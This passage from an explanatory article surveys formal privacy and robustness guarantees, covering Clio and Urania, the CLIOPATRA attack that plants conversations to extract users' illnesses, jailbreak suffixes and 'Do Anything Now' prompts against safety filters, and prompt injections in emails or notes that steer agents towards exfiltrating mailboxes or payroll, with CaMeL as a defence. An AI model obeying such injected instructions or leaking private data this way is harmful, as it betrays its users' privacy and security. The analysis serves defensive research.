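The first row shows that the redesign, which writes summaries from keywords, loses about 9% of the topics even without noise. Adding noise loses far more, and the resulting guarantee is weak. At an epsilon of 5, Urania misses 92% of the topics, yet someone who thinks it 10% likely that a particular conversation is in the data could, in the worst case, become 94% sure.

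Most of the loss comes from the clustering. As the budget shrinks, the private algorithm finds fewer usable centres and places some of them where there are no conversations. The number of groups falls from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. At the first step down, the number of groups falls by only 11%, but coverage falls by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

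Noise in the keyword counts also makes small topics harder to describe. At the weakest privacy setting, noise alone gives about one in 200 unused keywords five or more votes, so a real keyword needs more than about five to stand out. At the strictest setting, it needs more than about 23, which a dozen people with the same rare disease cannot produce.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Letting a language model propose the keyword list raised coverage from 0.461 to 0.589 at a total epsilon of 14. Liu and colleagues call Urania a first step and expect better private clustering to help further.

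### Why the judge preferred the private summaries

Across all settings and keyword lists, the judge preferred Urania's summary in 62 to 70% of comparisons, even when Urania had lost most of the topics. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this surprising and suggest that summaries based on common keywords can be more concise and focused.

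Topic coverage counts how many of the listed topics are missing, while the judge compares two labels for a single conversation. If 300 broad labels fit most conversations tolerably well, they can win most comparisons even though thousands of smaller topics disappear. Such labels are rarely wrong, but they don't help a reader find a specific topic.

Liu and colleagues give examples of how broad Urania's labels are. When a user asked how to convert the last character of a file to hexadecimal, the unprotected system filed the conversation under scripting and command-line tasks, while Urania filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". When another user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues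 think the judge may have mistaken breadth for completeness, and that people might notice the loss of detail more readily.

The win means little, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Urania may be good enough for somebody who wants to know roughly what most people do with a chatbot. But one of Anthropic's main reasons for building Clio was to find uses that nobody expected. That purpose depends on topic coverage, which the guarantee greatly reduced.

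### An attack on Clio

Liu and colleagues also tried a simple attack on both systems. They ran each system 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations, included one sensitive medical conversation in half of the runs, and then tried to tell from the summaries which runs those were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With so few runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. On this test, Clio's informal protections worked about as well as Urania's.

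A better attack gave a very different result, much as one did when Aerni and colleagues tested defences for image classifiers. In March 2026, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), which will appear at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reported the first attack designed for systems like Clio. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, so no real user was at risk. In each trial they mixed 1,000 real chats from a public collection with one artificial chat that mentioned a person's age, gender, symptoms and illness. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and had to identify the illness from 47 possibilities. The attacker could add chats to the system and read the descriptions it produced, but could not see the conversations.

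The attacker could abstain when unsure. When Qwen models ran Clio, the attacker named the illness in 65% of the chats and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker named it in 17% and was right every time. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right less than a quarter of the time on the same chats. The paper's abstract reports the 65% figure, but the 17% figure is more relevant to Anthropic's own system.

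The attack became much less effective with more data. In another set of trials with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26% of the target chats when there were 1,000 other chats, 8% when there were 10,000 and 2% when there were 100,000. The 2% represents two of 100 target chats, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's published studies have used between 250,000 and a few million conversations, where the rate would presumably be lower still. However, a low average rate does not help the two people whose illness the attacker learnt with certainty.

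Across the four model families that Annamalai and colleagues tested, Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker extracted the illness. It gave more than half of them the best possible rating, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that ages and genders are common. Anthropic's own test could not reveal this weakness. The auditor did well on examples with obvious private details, such as names and addresses, but it did not account for the chance that an age, a gender and a symptom together might identify one person.

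Human reviewers might do better, although Annamalai and colleagues also designed a stealthier version of the attack to get past them. With Claude models, this version worked about as often as the original, and only about 15% of the resulting descriptions contained an age, gender or symptom. The researchers did not test it on human reviewers.

### The same attack on Urania

Annamalai and colleagues then attacked a version of Urania that they had made as vulnerable as possible by using the list of illnesses as its keywords. The table shows how often the attacker was right when naming an illness.

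| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, epsilon 50 | Urania, epsilon 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The noise works like the spades in the card survey. It sometimes puts an unrelated illness into a description, so an attacker who reads "lung cancer" can no longer be sure that the victim has it.

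At an epsilon of 25, the formal guarantee gives practically no protection, so the protection in the last column has been shown only by experiment, and a cleverer attack might do better. Knop and Liu write that the guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, for instance through prompt injection. The results at an epsilon of 50 show that this claim is too strong. Urania's operators can still lower epsilon until the theorem rules out the attack, but doing so reduces coverage, as described above.

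Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both *CLIOPATRA* and the paper on Urania, so he had some interest in how Clio and Urania compared. But the attack on Clio does not depend on that comparison, and Anthropic did not dispute that this class of attack poses a risk.

### Anthropic's response and its privacy audit

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. They report that Anthropic replied promptly, commented on how feasible their threat model was, and acknowledged the overall risk. They also say Anthropic was exploring better detection of sensitive details at both the extraction and summary stages, and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

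In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which outside researchers used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own studies. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations it studied, more than earlier research had suggested. The researchers saw only descriptions, never the conversations themselves, and Anthropic's staff read every description before handing it over. Anthropic also published the descriptions.

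Before the release, Anthropic gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users or break its threat model in some other way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they found no violation, but they linked one group to a popular open-source program whose distinctive wording remained in the description. Anthropic did not count this as a violation because many unrelated people use the program, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

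The threat model assumes a capable attacker who knows how the system works, has all the published data, can use the best AI models and will search any public source. Anthropic also considers an attacker who plants conversations, which it thinks is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Anthropic publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, be grouped with the victim's, and get past both automated and human review.

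Random sampling strengthens this argument. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the victim's conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of being included, and an attacker can't raise that chance by planting more conversations. Sampling is less of an obstacle to an attacker who would accept any user's secrets, but *CLIOPATRA* did not test that kind of attack.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attack. Anthropic considered outsiders who plant conversations without knowing the study, and malicious researchers who can influence only its design, but not a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows the design and also plants conversations. Such a person would know the question in advance and might know the dates. Annamalai and colleagues add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations,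 perhaps millions, and cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this. They also doubt that better filtering will be enough without a formal guarantee.

The two sets of results are compatible because the specialists at Imperial College examined existing descriptions and had no opportunity to plant conversations. Their failure to identify anybody is good evidence that those descriptions are safe to publish, but it is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do to the next study. With a larger minimum group size, such an attacker would have to create more accounts, but planted conversations count towards the minimum, so no minimum rules out the attack.

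In *Research highlight*, a post about the attack, Ted took a position between the two. He thought Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable internal security, and analysed only a sample of conversations. He objected that the case for Clio's privacy relied on none of these reasons and presented the design as safe in itself, which implied that it would also be safe in a more open setting. He wrote this before the August release. Sampling still protects users, but his first reason no longer applies to the data Anthropic has published.

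### Cheaper guarantees for simpler questions

Differential privacy greatly reduces Urania's capability because Urania tries to discover thousands of small topics. The loss is much smaller with fewer, larger groups. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited pictures with Google's Gemini. It reports an epsilon of at most 0.04 for all its aggregate statistics combined, which would let a 10% suspicion rise only to about 10.4%. The analysis produced about 800 groups, with an average of up to 2,600 conversations per group, compared with about 150 per group in the simplified Clio. The study did not compare the results with an unprotected analysis, so nobody knows how many topics it missed.

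Answers to fixed questions lose even less accuracy under a formal guarantee. Anthropic's partners could ask multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and the system counted the answers. If a study asked 20 such questions about 250,000 conversations and used a total epsilon of 1 for them, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 28 conversations, or roughly 0.01% of the total. That would hardly matter for the study as a whole, but it would ruin the figures for a group of 100 conversations.

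Fixed questions also make it easier to protect everything a user has written, whereas Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that starts with a list of concepts chosen without looking at the private data. The system measures how closely each user's records relate to each concept, caps the user's total contribution, and adds noise to the sums. A language model writes the report from those sums, and a separate program checks the report's claims against them, because a private summary can still be wrong. But the system cannot discover a concept that is not on the list. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

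All of these methods still require users to trust the company that holds their conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that requires less trust. It analyses transcripts from Recorder, a Pixel phone app, if the user has agreed to help improve the product. The phone encrypts each transcript, and only approved programs running inside secure hardware can obtain the key. There, a small language model sorts the transcript into a fixed category, such as a business meeting or a note to oneself, and the system releases only noisy totals, with an epsilon of 1 for each user. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check which programs have access. The mathematical guarantee covers the totals, but the secrecy of the transcripts depends on the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that the current generation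 has known weaknesses.

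## Image classifiers with certified robustness

Certified robustness limits how much a small change to a picture can change a classifier's answer, much as differential privacy limits how much one record can change a result. In 2013 researchers discovered that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

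Most researchers measure the size of the alteration in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value. At the common limit of 8/255, an attacker may change every value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 size is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

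A guarantee against ℓ2 changes can be nearly useless against ℓ∞ changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74 in ℓ2, about 12 times the 36/255 that many ℓ2 guarantees cover. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, the same network classified only 21.0% of pictures correctly.

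### Broken defences and adversarial training

Early defences had no proofs of robustness, and most were later broken. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. These seven made it hard to calculate how to change an image to fool the classifier, but the researchers found ways to estimate it.

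The two defences that held up used adversarial training, which is still the most popular approach. It alters each picture during training, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network to give the right answer for the altered picture.

Researchers usually test such networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The share of pictures a network still classifies correctly under these attacks is its empirical robust accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its empirical robust accuracy.

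### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier an ℓ2 guarantee. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and answers with the most common class. Let pA be the probability that the classifier names the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it names the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

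R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 steps or 1,000 values by 5 steps each.

The noise works much as it does in differential privacy, and an earlier proof for this method used inequalities from that field. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the cloud is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that name the winning class on 90% of the copies, the least robust has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of 0.3 lowers the winner's share for that classifier from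 90% to 75%. A change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the answer can flip, so nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the vote alone.

The radius R is proportional to the noise level σ, so doubling the noise would double the radius if the votes stayed the same. But heavier noise hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The winning class then gets fewer votes, and sometimes the wrong class wins even without an attack. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy (on unaltered pictures) in brackets.

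| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The 2019 figures are out of date. Newer ones come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Its method cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes. The researchers certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives a clean accuracy of 88.6% for a larger classifier of the same family without smoothing. The guarantee therefore lowers clean accuracy by roughly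 10 points at the smaller radii and 20 at the larger ones.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,100 noisy copies per picture and accepted a one in 1,000 chance that a certificate is wrong. If each copy takes 10 milliseconds, one certified answer takes about 100 seconds. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies in the main sample get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 1.9. When the vote is too close, the system abstains.

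Researchers are reducing the computation that certification requires. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than those that use diffusion models, but less accurate on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

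### Networks that cannot change their output quickly

A different kind of ℓ2 certificate requires only one run of the network and involves no probabilities. Designers build every layer so that its outputs for any two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves. If the network then scores the right class far enough above the others, no small change to the image can alter the prediction.

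*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the most accurate networks of this type so far, with up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, the best network, trained with extra artificial images, had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet, the networks reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1.0, where smoothing reaches 64%.

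There is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in these networks. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes two ways of training them on CIFAR-10. One gives a clean accuracy of 91.5%, while the other gives a certified accuracy of 64.3% and a clean accuracy of 74%.

Adversarial training does better at larger ℓ2 radii, but it doesn't prove robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 20 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an average accuracy of 91.8% on clean images and 76.4% under attack. At the same radius, the best smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a certified accuracy of 62.8%.

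### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the usual tool for ℓ∞ changes. It replaces each colour value with the interval of values the attacker can give it, then calculates, layer by layer, an interval for every value the network computes. If the right class still has the highest score in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the answer.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. The attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes

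a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ + 1

Both a and b lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Next comes a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves these two alone. The second layer computes

c = (a + b − 1)/2 and d = (a − b + 1)/2

Substituting for a and b shows that c equals x₁ and d equals x₂, so both must still lie between 0.4 and 0.6. But IBP ignores connections between numbers such as a and b. It gets a lower limit of 0.3 for c by combining the smallest a with the smallest b, even though a is at its minimum of 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, which makes b 1.0. It gets an upper limit of 0.7 the same way.

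Repeating the two layers widens the interval to between 0.1 and 0.9, although the true range hasn't changed. Suppose the network answers "cat" whenever its first output exceeds 0.2. The attacker can't change that answer in either the two-layer or the four-layer network, but IBP can prove this only for the two-layer one.

In an ordinary deep network, the intervals soon become too wide to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues therefore trained networks to do well at the worst point of the IBP interval in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). This training adjusts the weights until the interval is fairly tight. In the example, the network would have to stop mixing the two numbers and separating them again. This restriction rules out many functions that an ordinary network could learn, so clean accuracy falls.

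Newer methods train on a mixture of the IBP bound and ordinary adversarial examples. A slower verifier then checks the finished network by splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially with network size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed up to 600 seconds per picture. If every picture took that long, checking CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures one at a time would take 69 days.

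### Certified and adversarial training compared

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compare the two kinds of training on the same seven-layer design. They trained one network adversarially, then trained a second for certification with IBP, using the first network's outputs as a guide. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All changes to the images are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

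| Data and size of change | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
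| | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten pictures for each adversarially trained network and ran out of time on all of them, so the zeros do not mean that these networks are fragile. When De Palma tested a similar network on 500 TinyImageNet pictures, the verifier certified 17.4% of them.

On the digits, certification reduces accuracy by almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network's accuracy is 20 points lower than the adversarially trained network's on clean images and 5 points lower under attack. However, the certified network's true robust accuracy is known to be between 35.8% and 36.7%, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from about zero to 42.0%. A new attack would have to succeed on about one in seven of the images that the adversarially trained network now classifies correctly under attack to bring its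 accuracy below the certified network's guaranteed 35.8%.

The loss is much greater when the best networks of each kind are compared. The most robust of 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.3% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean pictures, so empirical protection lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points. The certified record is much lower, at 41.8% certified accuracy and 54.8% clean accuracy. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reached it in 2024 in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, using a specialised design and ten million artificial training pictures. Melis and colleagues did not surpass it at 8/255.

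Requiring a proof thus lowers clean accuracy by another 39 points. The adversarially trained network classifies more images correctly under the strongest known attacks than the certified network does without an attack. Part of the difference comes from scale. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly improved beyond about a million synthetic images, regardless of network size, whereas earlier work found that larger adversarially trained networks gained more from such data.

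### When certified training reduces robustness

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared four certified training methods, including IBP, with adversarial training. They found that certified training usually produced both lower clean accuracy and lower robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, where certified training was more robust.

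They suggest the main cause is neurons that an attacker could switch either on or off, because the bounds are loosest for those neurons. Allowing larger changes to the image creates more of them. The gap also widens when the classes are close together, because an overestimate of the changes an attacker can cause is then more likely to extend into another class.

These 2023 figures overstate today's gap. The method of Melis and colleagues loses only 4 points under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although the two studies used different networks. The gap is smaller partly because certified networks can learn from an adversarially trained network, whose internal features De Palma trained them to imitate. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 70.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point and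 had no clear effect on robustness.

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that certified training with plain IBP even beat a strong form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large and the network was shallow. This fits the example above, since the intervals have fewer layers in which to widen in a shallow network.

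### Attackers outside the certified range

All of these guarantees cover only small changes to the picture, and most real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Somebody who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign. A sticker that covers 5% of a standard ImageNet picture and changes each colour value there by half its range would produce a change with an ℓ2 size of about 43, more than 14 times the largest radius in the smoothing table. An attacker could also photograph the sign from an odd angle, or send a picture unlike anything in the training data.

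The certificate also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable. Certified accuracy corrects for this on test pictures by counting only correct answers, but a new picture from a user has no correct label to check against.

Supporters of certification reply that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had only passed tests, and that a proof rules out every future attack within its range. Cohen et al. and Altstidl et al. both give this as a reason for their work. The record of broken defences is a good reason to distrust a new defence, but a weaker one to reject adversarial training, which has withstood years of attacks. The reply also doesn't answer the objection about stickers, because a proof for small changes doesn't cover large ones.

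The objection applies to adversarial training too, since developers usually train and test these models with small changes. But developers give up much less by choosing it. At ℓ∞ 8/255, I would not give up 39 points of clean accuracy for a proof about attacks that a real attacker need not use. Certification is much easier to justify for handwritten digits, or for very small ℓ2 changes, where LipNeXt keeps clean accuracy above 92%.

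### A certified filter for language models

Someone attacking a language model has even less reason to keep changes small. A user who wants instructions for making a bomb can add a visible string of nonsense, longer than the request itself, to get past the model's safety training. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a guarantee that holds for added text up to a set length, however visible it is.

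Erase-and-check uses an ordinary safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the system checks the whole prompt, then erases the last token and checks again, repeating this until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the system will also block the altered prompt.

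The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. On a standard collection, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained on requests from the same collection. By comparison, adding 20 tokens to harmful requests could reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on them to 16%.

The guarantee requires many more checks when the attacker can add text elsewhere. The table gives the approximate number for a 100-token prompt.

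| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 300 | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 167,000 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

At 1,000 checks a second, the last case would take about 22 billion years. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters tokens this way, but even two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens would require over a million checks.

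Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. The Llama 2 version wrongly blocked 3% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the system blocks more than 30 harmless prompts for every harmful one it catches.

Kumar and colleagues accept that many applications may not need the guarantee, and they offer faster versions without it. One checks a random selection of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the prompts produced by a well-known attack program.

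Even the full method is easy to evade. It covers only added text, so an attacker can reword the request, translate it or put it in code. Many jailbreaks, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts, add hundreds of words, far more than 20 tokens. The guarantee also depends on the filter classifying the original request as harmful, so it gives little protection against prompt injection. The hidden instruction in such an attack may be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email.

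## Agents protected from prompt injection by design: CaMeL

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as programs that read email, search a drive or pay a bill. At every step, the model receives the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far as one long text, then chooses the next tool to call. Prompt injections, the hidden instructions that threaten systems such as Clio, can do more harm here because an agent can act on them. An attacker can plant them by sending an email or editing a web page, without breaking into anything. If an email contains instructions to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger, the model may obey because it can't reliably tell the stranger's sentences from the user's.

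Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, compares it with an older attack on databases, in which people typed commands into forms that expected data (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately. Nobody knows how to separate the two reliably inside a language model, so several research groups now do it outside the model.

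### Why filters and training do not bound the risk

Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive through tools, and add filters, often language models themselves, that look for attacks. Both defences make attacks fail more often, but they rely on a model to recognise an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model misses it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, expect such defences to remain fragile, and note that adversarial examples are still an open problem for image classifiers after more than a decade.

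Tests with adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, support this view. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which such attackers got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no attacks had succeeded in earlier reported tests of some defences that adaptive attackers have since broken. Those earlier tests used fixed lists of attacks. Willison adds that a defence that stops 99% of attacks would fail by the ordinary standards of computer security, because attackers look for the other 1%.

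### How CaMeL carries out a request

In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described a system called CaMeL in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool a language model, and arrange the system so that a fooled model can do little damage. CaMeL has three parts:

1. **The planner** is a language model that sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
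2. **The reader** is a second language model, which extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. It cannot call tools, and the planner never sees its answers.
3. **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's title. The planner might write this program:

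```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Suppose an outsider who can edit the notes has inserted an instruction to send her the payroll. The planner never reads the notes, so she can't add a step to the program. She may still trick the reader into giving her own address as Bob's and "payroll" as the title. But the interpreter has recorded that both values came from the notes and that only the finance department may read the payroll file. If the policy allows an attachment to go only to people who may read it, the interpreter stops at the last line and can ask the user to decide. If the notes are genuine and Bob is a known contact with access to the document, the interpreter sends the email without asking.

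Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023. His design prevented the outsider from adding steps but not from changing the address. CaMeL prevents both by adding the interpreter's tags and policies.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's central property, control-flow integrity, requires the agent's tool calls to follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Untrusted text may determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new branch. CaMeL is also meant to enforce its policies on every tool call. The threat model assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request.

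Control-flow integrity follows almost directly from the design, since the planner cannot follow an instruction it never receives. Enforcing the policies is harder, because the interpreter has to track every value correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that no theorem shows CaMeL's interpreter does this, and they found two gaps. First, a program might set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never tags the variable as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. Second, CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track, and repeated refusals can reveal a secret one bit at a time.

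CaMeL is therefore a strong security design with only part of a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues supply the missing part, but only for their own small programming language for agents. They give a machine-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted actions, except by preventing the program from finishing or where the program explicitly accepts an untrusted value. They tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

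In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues place this kind of attack outside CaMeL's threat model. Tracking where data came from can't help much, because the user has asked the agent to do what an untrusted file says. The system can only refuse all such requests or accept the risk.

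The guarantee also does not cover misleading text that triggers no forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of the day's email, a malicious message can make the model that reads it produce a false or empty summary. No tool call breaks a policy, but the user may make a bad decision based on the summary.

The guarantee also depends on the policies. If a policy lets the agent send any file to anyone in the company, an attacker can make it send the payroll to a colleague. Debenedetti and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved, partly because people must write and maintain these policies and partly because users who face constant requests for approval start to approve everything. Some useful rules are also hard to express as CaMeL policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every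 incident before it finishes. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require a later call. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs, but it sometimes rejects safe programs because it allows for paths through a loop that the program could never take.

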